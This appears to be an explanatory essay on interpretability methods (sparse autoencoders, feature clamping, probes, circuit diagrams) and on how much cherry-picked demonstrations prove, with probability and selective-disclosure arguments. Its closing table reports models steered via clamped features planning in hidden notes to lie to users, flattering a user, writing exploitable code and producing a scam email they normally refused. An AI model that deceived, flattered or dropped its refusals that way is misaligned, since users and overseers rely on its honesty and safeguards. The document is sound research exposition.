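# Qualitative Demonstrations as Evidence for AI Alignment Methods

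## Features, steering, circuits, and what a demonstration claims

For one day in May 2024, anyone could use a chatbot named Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, had produced this behaviour by turning up one internal signal that tracks mentions of the bridge while the model ran, without giving the model an instruction or training it further. Golden Gate Claude is a well-known example of a *qualitative demonstration*, in which one or a few chosen examples are presented to persuade, without a measured success rate over a defined set of cases. A *systematic evaluation* tests a method on cases that the testers fix in advance or draw at random, and compares its score with that of another method. Vivid examples made several methods in AI alignment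 (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) widely known. Most of those methods come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

The demonstrations discussed here are meant to show that a method works. Researchers also stage demonstrations of a model misbehaving, for instance by lying to a tester, and one authentic lie is enough to refute the belief that the model never lies. But one success doesn't establish that a method will work again, which is usually what the person demonstrating it hopes the audience will expect.

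### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the main channel for them, the residual stream, as a path from input to output that each layer reads from and writes to. The activations contain whatever the model has computed about the text so far, but nothing marks which numbers carry which information.

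Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons, the network's smallest computing units, respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, according to a figure cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

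One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. It represented more of them when each feature was usually zero. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like a faint version of others, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

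Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82; if it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training for low loss therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Under either explanation, the individual neuron is the wrong unit to interpret, and interpretability researchers instead look for *features*, which are directions in the activations that they take to stand for concepts.

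### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen, with *x* for the activations at one token, the encoder computes

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder tries to rebuild the original from the result:

$$\hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

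The vector *z* has many more entries than *x*, one per feature. The function σ sets an entry to zero if it is negative or, in some designs, if it falls below a learned threshold. Each row of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of *z* gives the amount of that direction in the mix. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, *S(z)* is a sparsity penalty that grows as more features switch on or as they switch on more strongly, and λ sets the trade-off between the two.

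In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper behind Golden Gate Claude, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

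The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, but doesn't measure whether those features mean anything to a person. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat these questions separately. They note that an SAE can reconstruct well with features that have no clear meaning, and that even a feature with a clear meaning may not be part of the model's own computation.

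### Clamping, and how it differs from adding a vector

*Steering* means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. *Clamping* is steering that holds one SAE feature at a fixed value. It goes like this:

1. Encode the activations *x* into *z*, and record what the SAE failed to capture, the error *e = x − x̂*.
2. Overwrite the entry for one feature, *f*, with a chosen value α. Leave every other entry alone. The result is *z′*.
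3. Decode *z′*.
4. Add the error *e* back, and let the model's remaining layers run on the sum.

Templeton and colleagues did this at every token. They stated α as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation in the SAE's training data, and they usually had to exceed that maximum to get interesting results. For the bridge feature, they used ten times the maximum. At around a hundred times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

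The fourth step is easy to overlook. The error can hold up to about a third of the variance, so a researcher who passed on the bare reconstruction would change the model's behaviour partly by throwing information away. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping the error makes the arithmetic simple, because almost everything cancels. For a single clamped feature with decoder direction *d_f* and ordinary activation *z_f*, the new activations are

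$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

So clamping is also a way of adding a vector. Vector steering uses *x′ = x + s·v* with the same strength *s* at every token. It is the default method in the *Steering* tool on Neuronpedia, a public website where visitors can try out features on open models. Where the feature is inactive, which for most features is nearly everywhere, clamping it to *s* does the same thing as steering with strength *s*. The two methods differ where the feature is already active. Clamping to zero therefore changes only the tokens where the feature is active, while subtracting a fixed vector shifts every token.

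The origin of a steering vector matters when judging demonstrations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone naming a concept beforehand. Vector addition can use a direction from any source, including the difference between a model's average activations on texts that contain a concept and on texts that don't. A chatbot that keeps mentioning a bridge when steered is good evidence that the direction used pushes the model towards that topic, but much weaker evidence that finding the direction required an SAE.

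### Labels, probes and circuit diagrams

An SAE numbers its features but doesn't describe them. Because there can be millions, researchers use a language model to write the descriptions, a practice known as *automatic labelling*. An early large effort, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, though its descriptions were worse than human ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out the usual procedure for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of text through the model, then showed a second model 40 short excerpts on which a feature fired, with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to describe the feature. A scoring model then used only the description to predict which other excerpts would activate the feature. They estimated that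 describing a million features would cost $200. The label depends on which excerpts are chosen. Using only the strongest activations tends to give crisp descriptions that miss much of what the feature responds to, while sampling evenly across all strengths can give vague ones. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples across the range, limits the description to 20 words, and checks on 50 documents whether it predicts how strongly the feature fires.

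Label scores also need careful interpretation. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, asks the judge about 14 excerpts, ten of them random, so a judge that marked every excerpt inactive would be right about ten times. Most such scores cover only the texts that activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe a feature from its decoder direction, without using excerpts.

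A *linear probe* starts with a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher collects labelled texts (honest and dishonest statements, say) and fits a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. The probe can then score any new text. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations and do not by themselves identify the variables that cause a model's behaviour. If all the dishonest statements in the training set came from novels, the probe might detect fiction rather than dishonesty. Still, probes take little compute and are well understood, so they are a natural *baseline*, a simpler or standard method that a new one has to beat.

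A *circuit diagram* is a graph of the internal components that, according to its makers, produce a behaviour. The nodes are features or other components, and the arrows stand for influence. If a model completes "The capital of the country where Toyota has its headquarters is" with "Tokyo", a diagram might show a Toyota feature feeding a Japan feature, which joins a feature for capital cities to raise the probability of "Tokyo". An *attribution graph* is a circuit diagram for a single prompt, with arrows based on estimates of how much each component contributed. *J-Space* (2026) recounts that Anthropic used circuit tracing to exhibit multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and multilingual circuits in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard such estimated arrows as candidates for testing. To establish the circuit, a researcher has to intervene on the Japan feature and check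 that the later features respond as the diagram predicts. A null result can also mislead, because a model with two routes to "Tokyo" may still give the right answer after the researcher blocks the route it normally uses.

### Four claims that one example can carry

In an invented example, a researcher finds an SAE feature labeled "doubt about medical claims". When a user asks whether raw garlic cures ear infections, the unmodified model says it does. The researcher clamps the feature to five times its maximum, and the model now answers that no good evidence supports the remedy. A blog post shows the two answers side by side.

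The modest reading is an *existence* claim, that the effect occurs at all. The pair of answers provides most of the evidence for this. Some doubt remains, since a model's answers vary from run to run and a push of that size in any direction might have changed this one. Repeating the test a few times and steering some unrelated features at matched strength would resolve that doubt. When Templeton and colleagues introduce the bridge feature and three others, their stated aim is likewise only to show that interpretable features exist. Even a solid existence claim describes the effect of the manipulation, not how the model ordinarily judges remedies. For example, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit, from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, that changed a model's answer by activating a pathway that had been dormant until the edit.

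*Reliability* is the claim that the effect occurs in most cases. To support it, the blog post would need to report a *denominator*, the number of cases tried, including those not shown. The researcher could write down 200 false remedies before looking at any output and report how many the clamped model corrects. Testing 200 sound treatments as well would show whether the model now disputes those too. Both tests would still cover only one feature. If the post is meant to promote SAE steering in general, the researcher has to draw concepts at random and report how many had a feature that worked. Bricken and colleagues separated claims about particular features from claims about features in general in 2023. One part of their paper offers an "existence proof" from several features, and another argues about the typical feature.

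A claim of *competitiveness* is a claim that the method beats simpler ones, such as adding "Say so when the evidence is weak" to the prompt. Testing it means comparing the clamped feature with that prompt, and perhaps with a vector from a few dozen labelled texts, using the same questions and the same amount of tuning for each. The comparison should include side effects, because a method that corrects more answers about remedies but garbles one answer in ten may not be the better one. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had not rigorously evaluated their features against other steering methods.

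The most consequential claim is *safety value*, meaning that the method helps with a real alignment task. The garlic question is only a stand-in for such a task. A real one might be to reduce harmful medical advice from a deployed assistant more than the developer's existing safeguards do, over long conversations and with users who push back. When Anthropic announced the research on Claude 3 Sonnet, it wrote that it had yet to show that the safety-relevant features could improve safety.

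Lamsiyah and colleagues rank a few selected successes as weak evidence that a feature can control behaviour on a task. That seems right for three of the four claims but too harsh for existence, which one well-controlled example can be enough to establish. A method can also meet a later claim without meeting the earlier ones. For example, a clamp that corrects 30% of false remedies is unreliable, but it is competitive if the best prompt corrects 10%. Similarly, an auditing method that finds a real hidden flaw once in fifty attempts could have considerable safety value if a person can check each lead with little effort.

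## How much a selected example can prove

The researcher with the garlic example might have tried one false remedy before writing the blog post, or two hundred. Readers see the same pair of answers in both cases, but they should draw very different conclusions, and elementary probability is enough to work out how different.

### One success from N tries

Suppose a method gives a striking result with probability *p* on each try. A presenter makes *N* tries, shows one success if there is one, and publishes nothing if there isn't. The presenter's chance of having something to show is one minus the chance that every try fails:

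$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose a reader believes that the method is either reliable, with *p* = 0.5, or unreliable, with *p* = 0.01, and puts the chance that it is reliable at 20%. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of having something to show if the method is reliable, divided by the chance if it is unreliable. The reader updates on the example by multiplying the prior odds (1 to 4) by this ratio. If the presenter made a single try, the ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50, the odds become 12.5 to 1, and the reader should be about 93% sure that the method is reliable. This probability drops quickly as the number of tries grows.

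| Tries | Chance of a success to show, reliable method | Chance of a success to show, unreliable method | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability that the method is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 93% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | about 10 | 72% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | about 1.6 | 28% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.996% | about 1 | 20% |

Most of the drop occurs because more searching makes an unreliable method more likely to produce an example. With a reliable method, the presenter is almost certain to have an example after ten tries, so further searching barely changes the chance. With an unreliable one, the presenter will probably have an example after about 1/*p* tries, which here is a hundred. A thousand tries isn't many for someone browsing a dictionary of several million features.

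Suppose instead that the presenter draws ten cases at random and shows all of them. Five successes would favour the reliable method by about ten million to one. Two would favour it by about 10.6 to 1, roughly the same as a single success that the presenter has picked from ten cases. Only one success in the ten would favour the unreliable method by about 9 to 1. For a reader who starts with a 20% probability that the method is reliable, one success from ten tries raises that probability to 72% if it is shown alone, but lowers it to under 3% if the nine failures are shown too. This is because a lone example is compatible with five or six successes that the presenter left out, and the full record rules those out. Selection does harm by hiding the other results, so a reader who has all ten can ignore which one the presenter likes best.

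Ten random cases are enough here only because the two success rates are so far apart. If the unreliable method worked 30% of the time, five successes in ten would favour the reliable one by just 2.4 to 1.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real searches often break both assumptions. A hundred rewordings of the garlic question may succeed or fail together. In that case they count as little more than one try, and picking the best of them barely weakens the evidence about that question, though a success is little evidence about other remedies. A presenter who adjusts the clamping strength after each failure raises *p* along the way and will have a success to show sooner than the formula implies.

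*N* is the maximum number of tries the presenter was willing to make, and someone willing to make a thousand may stop at the first success. If that person reports which try succeeded, the relevant probability is that of a first success on try *n*, which is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). The likelihood ratio is then 50 for the first try, about 25 for the second and about 3 for the fifth. From the seventh try on it is below 1, so a report that the method first worked on the seventh try is slight evidence that it is unreliable.

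### Structure too rich to be chance

This arithmetic requires knowing what counts as a success and which hypotheses to compare. In a young field, people may know neither. The best defence of qualitative work, Olah and Jermyn's essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, March 2024), starts from that problem.

Olah and Jermyn first criticize reliance on summary statistics. Anscombe's quartet, a standard teaching example, consists of four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation, but they look nothing alike when plotted. Mature fields can rely on single numbers because their researchers have learned what those numbers track. In interpretability, Olah and Jermyn argue, researchers sometimes define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it with great care, even though the assumed correspondence is the weak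 point. For example, their own group tried a new sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, for training feature dictionaries. The summary statistics looked promising, but the researchers found that the statistics were misleading when they inspected the features themselves.

They also point out that a single number can help researchers decide between two known theories but can't lead them to a third. A physicist in the 1800s comparing explanations of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, however good the measurements. They think researchers in such a field must first find out which hypotheses deserve a test, and that this requires looking at rich, unsummarised data.

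This is a good argument for looking at examples, but a weaker one for publishing a few of them. The researchers who caught the problem with the tanh penalty could inspect any feature in their dictionary, whereas the reader of a gallery sees only the features that somebody else picked.

Olah and Jermyn answer that reader with what they call the *signal of structure*: a pattern in the observations that can't be an artefact of measurement or have come from another source, so it must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. A lens can distort an image, but it can't produce a tissue of little compartments that isn't there. They make the same case for DeepDream, which alters an image to exaggerate the patterns an image-recognition network detects in it, and for the orderly weights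 between curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, one such network. In their view, cherry-picking doesn't undermine these examples, because Hooke's cells would show something real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them.

The selection formula bears this out, for one kind of claim. Let *p* be the chance that a single feature looks this structured by pure accident, and suppose that it is 10⁻¹². Even if someone searched all 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE and published only the best, the chance of finding one such accident is

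$$1-(1-10^{-12})^{34{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.000034$$

or about one in 29,000. The search multiplied the chance of a fluke by 34 million and still left it negligible. A reader can therefore accept that the structure exists without knowing how many features the presenter went through.

The same search doesn't support a claim of reliability. If half the features in a dictionary have a clear meaning, a presenter who searches 34 million of them will find about 17 million good ones. If only one in a million does, the presenter will still find about 34, which is plenty for a gallery. The presenter is practically certain to have something to show in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the reader can't tell from the gallery which dictionary it came from. Hooke's drawing similarly established that cells exist, but not what share of living tissue consists of them.

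The existence argument depends on the figure of 10⁻¹², which is only an illustration. If the chance of an impressive accident were one in a million per feature, a full search would turn up about 34 of them. Hooke's cells are so unlikely to be an accident that an error of several orders of magnitude in the estimate wouldn't matter. It is harder to estimate how likely twenty text excerpts are to share a theme by chance, because the texts researchers run a model on are already full of themes.

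Olah and Jermyn recognize a version of this problem and make an exception for it. *Saliency maps* are images that mark the parts of a photograph on which a network's output supposedly depends. Some look strikingly detailed, but much of the detail comes from the photograph. A later check found that some methods produced much the same image for networks with random weights. Olah and Jermyn advise considering every source the structure could have come from before crediting the network. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, adds that apparent structure may come from the researchers' own minds, as well as from the input data or the model's processing.

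All of these can affect SAE features. A feature that fires on sentences about bridges looks tidy partly because people write about bridges, and partly because readers are good at spotting what a list of excerpts has in common. *Position* recommends testing an interpretation on data where the proposed mechanism still applies but rival shortcuts fail. For the invented feature "doubt about medical claims", the test data might include confident medical textbooks and sceptical film reviews, which separate doubt from medicine.

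The essay calls it "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and suggests that this may be one reason scientists distrust it. It adds that in a mature field, people have already found the glaring patterns, and what remains takes careful work to tease apart. Its defence of qualitative research therefore applies much better to a discovery like Hooke's than to the thousandth entry in a feature gallery.

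### When the audience knows the selection rule

Economists have studied selected evidence for decades. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who holds *N* pieces of data about a product and may withhold or blur any of them but can't lie. If the buyer can detect withholding, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters, because the buyer treats any gap as bad news. A salesman with a mediocre product would rather prove it's mediocre than let the buyer assume it's worse. Once salesmen with mediocre products disclose, buyers think even less of the products whose salesmen stay silent. Later economists call this *unravelling*.

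The result changes when the buyer can take in only *k* of *N* observations. Milgrom shows that there is then an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer knows this and assumes that each hidden observation is no better than the worst one reported. This assumption narrows down the hidden observations somewhat when the reported ones vary in quality, but if a blog post shows three perfect successes, it rules out almost nothing about the rest.

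In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory version of this game that illustrates how *k* and *N* together affect how much the receiver learns. A sender sees *N* balls drawn from an urn and the urn's colour, which is equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball carries a letter from A to D, and As make up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one. The sender shows up to *k* balls to a receiver, who guesses how likely it is that the urn is red. The sender earns more for a higher guess, whatever the urn's colour. Both players know *N*. In the theory, the correlation between the urn's colour and the guess is the measure of how much the receiver learns.

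| Balls the sender may show | *N* = *k* (no choice) | *N* = 10 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

The selection formula explains the collapse at fifty balls. A yellow urn yields at least one A in fifty draws with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, so an A proves almost nothing. Farina and colleagues prove that, for any fixed *k*, the correlation falls to zero as *N* grows, provided that the evidence comes in a finite number of grades and each grade is possible in every state of the world.

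The 0.85 is more surprising, because it means that three balls picked from ten are more informative than three drawn at random. Ten draws from a red urn contain at least three As about 90% of the time, while ten draws from a yellow urn do so only about 7% of the time. If a sender with ten draws doesn't show three As, that is therefore strong evidence that the urn is yellow. With fifty draws, the yellow urn usually produces three As as well, so the picked balls are no longer more informative than random ones.

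When 414 students played the game for money, the senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts. When they had no extra balls to choose from, they showed only about two thirds of the balls they could have. When they had ten or fifty to choose from, they showed at least 95% of the number allowed, because they nearly always had good ones to show. The receivers discounted what they were shown more as *N* rose, though not enough. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to show exactly *k* items does little when *N* is large. By the same reasoning, a journal that required three examples in every interpretability paper would change little if researchers could pick the three from thousands.

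*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that, for results on a continuous scale, a sample selected from a large pool can be more useful to a decision maker than a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, a University of Copenhagen news item about the work, gives the example of an examiner who must either ask questions at random or let the candidate choose favourites from a larger batch. Which is better depends on the distribution's *reverse hazard rate*, the probability density at a given score divided by the probability of scoring no higher. Selection always helps the decision maker if this rate is log-supermodular, meaning that a better true state raises it by a larger factor at high scores than at low ones, and always hurts if the opposite holds. Selection therefore helps when measurements have normally distributed noise.

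Suppose each test of a method returns the method's true quality plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten tests overstates the quality by 1.54 on average, but its standard deviation is only about 0.59. A reader who knows that the presenter picked the best of ten can therefore subtract 1.54 and get a more precise estimate than one random test would give.

That subtraction requires *N*. The best of a hundred tests overstates the quality by 2.51, so a reader who doesn't know whether *N* was ten or a hundred is unsure of the correction by almost a full point, which is more than the noise that selection removed. The reader also needs to know how widely results scatter. If one method's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the best of a hundred will be about 7.5 for the first and about 8.0 for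 the second, so the worse method will have the better best example.

Most interpretability demonstrations resemble the urn more than the bell curve, because they tend to either succeed or fail. For example, the chatbot either talks about the bridge or it doesn't. After one complete success, more searching can't find a better example that would distinguish a good method from a weaker one.

### When nobody reports the denominator

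A typical blog post gives neither *N* nor the rule its author used to choose the examples. Milgrom mentions this situation, in which *N* varies and the buyer can't verify it, but doesn't explore it. A reader can still average over the possibilities. Suppose the reader of the first example thinks 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries are equally likely, whether or not the method is reliable. The likelihood ratio is then about 2, and the probability that the method is reliable rises from 20% to only about 33%. The possibility of 100 or more tries keeps the increase small, even though the reader thinks ten or fewer are just as likely.

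A presenter who succeeded on a single try has evidence worth 93%, but it loses most of that value if the presenter doesn't report the number of tries. Unravelling should solve this, but only if readers can check the number. Presenters who needed only one try would have every reason to say so, and readers could then treat silence as a sign of a long search. But anyone can write "first try", and a failed attempt leaves no trace unless someone kept a log or fixed the list of cases in advance.

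Readers cannot easily detect selection from the examples themselves, because a presenter with room for many examples can include some failures. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) works out the best strategy for such a presenter, which is roughly to claim that things are somewhat better than they are and then release a large body of data that resembles what would be seen if the claim were true. In a feature gallery, that would mean including a few poor examples. Their presence is therefore weak evidence that the presenter drew the features at random.

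Even an auditor with access to the procedure may struggle to detect cherry-picking. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". Many such statements can be true of one decision. In the paper's fictional case, a lender's model would also have approved a woman's application if she had identified as male, but the lender gives her an explanation about income and years of work instead. The paper counts an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. However, the provider can look at the candidates before announcing a criterion, and several respectable criteria will usually be available. In the experiments, the ordinary variation among valid explanations was often larger than the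 effect of cherry-picking on the usual quality measures. Hinns and colleagues recommend setting the procedure in advance rather than trying to detect selection later.

Presenters can also lose from selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) considers a researcher who privately runs a trial in two cities and reports only the better result. In the simplest case, the treatment adds zero or one point in each city, with equal chances, and a patient's score without treatment is zero or one, also with equal chances. A top score of 2 from a single honest trial implies an average effect across the cities of 0.75. If the evaluator knows that the researcher picked the better of two results, the same score implies about 0.71. Suppose the treatment is worth adopting only if the average effect exceeds 0.73. The evaluator would accept a top score from an honest trial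 but must reject every score from a researcher who can select. Both are then worse off, which the paper calls a credibility crisis, and both would gain from a procedure that credibly prevents selection.

Partial disclosure already helps. OpenAI illustrated its announcement of the language model GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), with text samples that its staff had chosen by hand. It acknowledged "some meta-cherry-picking" in a footnote and said in the main text that getting a good sample took a few tries. It reported that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but could do poorly on technical ones. The post gives no count behind the 50%, and OpenAI itself judged what was "reasonable". Still, a reader who trusted the figure had an estimate of *p*, which no number of hand-picked samples could have supplied. Three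 months later, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling setting, so anyone who doubted the estimate could check it by counting the reasonable outputs in a random sample.

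## Golden Gate Claude and the feature galleries

Interpretability researchers also present hand-picked samples, a practice that began with image models. To make a *feature visualisation*, a researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels, step by step, to raise the activation of one neuron in an image-recognition network. The picture shows what activates that neuron most, such as curves or fur. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised the technique in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Researchers often print these pictures beside the photographs that activate the same neuron most strongly.

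Both kinds of picture show only what activates a neuron most strongly. Bricken and colleagues later counted this as a weakness of their group's earlier evaluations. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to just one if the reader sees only its strongest examples. A *feature gallery* for a language model, which shows each feature with a label and the texts that activate it most, carries the same risk.

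### Four cherry-picked features and a blind score

Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer language model that writes very poor text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of the layer's 512 neurons and focused on one with 4,096 features. They described four features in detail, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits).

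The team said these features were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". A short program can recognise Arabic script or a run of the letters A, C, G and T, so the team could check a feature's activity against an independent test of whether the concept was present. Nobody can write such a program for text about fantasy games, the team's example of a more typical feature.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature labeled "Arabic script" fired. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. When the team held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the output switched to Arabic script. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first.

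The correlation between a feature and its program was 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and only 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the program, which also flagged other unusual strings, such as hexadecimal numbers, and they may well be right. A gallery of top excerpts would have made all four features look equally clean.

The team used a blind test to assess the typical feature. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 412 slices of the activation range, taken from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which slices came from features and which from neurons. A slice scored higher if he could give a confident, specific explanation that fitted both its texts and the words the feature made more likely. The team regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median slice scored 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant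 that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis.

Claude then repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron and used the explanation to judge whether that feature or neuron promoted a given word. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Few demonstrations come with a count of all the cases examined, as this one does. However, Jermyn had a stake in the result, and blinding gave less protection than usual because a single clear theme hinted that the item being scored was a feature. The team also left out 168 features that never fired and 292 that almost never did, together about 11% of the dictionary. But they published every feature in an online browser with a random sort, so a sceptical reader could draw a fresh sample and score it.

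The team also ran a control to check that the features didn't merely reflect themes already present in the texts. They randomly shuffled their model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the new features fired on a single token, and others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. The team couldn't make much sense of the second group and concluded that training the model had added structure beyond what was in the text. They reached this conclusion by inspecting the features, without blind scoring, and invited readers to do the same.

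### An April Fools' gallery

Some SAE researchers evidently knew how easily such displays charm people. On April Fools' Day 2024 they posted a gallery of supposedly randomly selected features. One fired on DNA and, on closer inspection, specifically on the DNA of Japanese rats. Another's activation strengths spelled out "let me out of the box" when read as Morse code. The last feature was for criticism of criticism of criticism of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement.

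The parodists joked that features which look meaningless often become interpretable after some tweaking of the display. Bricken and colleagues had seriously reported that some of their features made no sense at first but did after deeper inspection. Deeper inspection can lead to a real discovery, but it can also mean trying one reading after another until something fits, and the finished gallery entry looks the same in both cases.

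### Millions of features from a commercial model

In 2023, many people doubted that the method would work on anything larger than a one-layer toy model. Seven weeks after the parody, Templeton and colleagues responded with three dictionaries for a model that Anthropic was then selling to customers. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" opened with four features representing the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, popular tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The researchers chose these features because their meanings were straightforward, and wrote that they weren't meant to be representative. The printed excerpts came from the 20 texts that activated each feature most, and a link led to a larger random sample.

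No short program can recognise a tourist attraction, so the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, rate about a thousand activations of each feature on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0: the feature has nothing to do with the text.
- 1: the feature is related to the text only vaguely, or to a part far from the tokens where it fired.
- 2: the feature is loosely related to those tokens, or related to text near them.
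- 3: the feature cleanly identifies the tokens where it fired.

Strong activations scored very well for all four features, while weak ones scored lower. The bridge feature, for instance, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges.

These scores measure *specificity*, how often the concept is present when the feature fires, but not *sensitivity*, how often the feature fires when the concept is present. A feature could score 3 every time it fires and still not fire on most texts about its concept, which would make it a poor detector of, say, deception. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found sensitivity hard to measure because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they ran the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active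 each time.

The paper does include random samples. The researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by eye and judged the features significantly more interpretable. They also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 of each and predict where each one would fire, and its predictions were more accurate for the features on average. Random features also scored higher than random neurons on the 0-to-3 scale. These comparisons support a claim about features in general, which the four opening examples can't. Neurons are a weak baseline, though, because their poor interpretability was the reason for training dictionaries.

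Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even in a dictionary of 34 million features, the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. So not finding a feature for a dangerous idea is weak evidence that the model lacks the idea.

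### Twelve features under the clamp

People remember the paper mostly for its steering. Templeton and colleagues clamped features one at a time and printed the model's ordinary output beside the altered one.

| Feature | Strength (× highest observed activation) | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Transport infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't |
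| Errors in code | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | Gave the result that faulty code would have produced without its bug |
| Addition | 5 | Read a multiplication as an addition |
| Insecure code | 5 | Wrote code with a memory bug that attackers can exploit |
| Awareness of gender bias | 5 | Used only "she" and "her" for a nurse, then discussed the stereotype |
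| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user a genius for "inventing" an old saying |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned in its working notes to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Admitted that it couldn't forget a word on request |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and self-condemnation |
| AI assistant | −2 | Described itself as a person |

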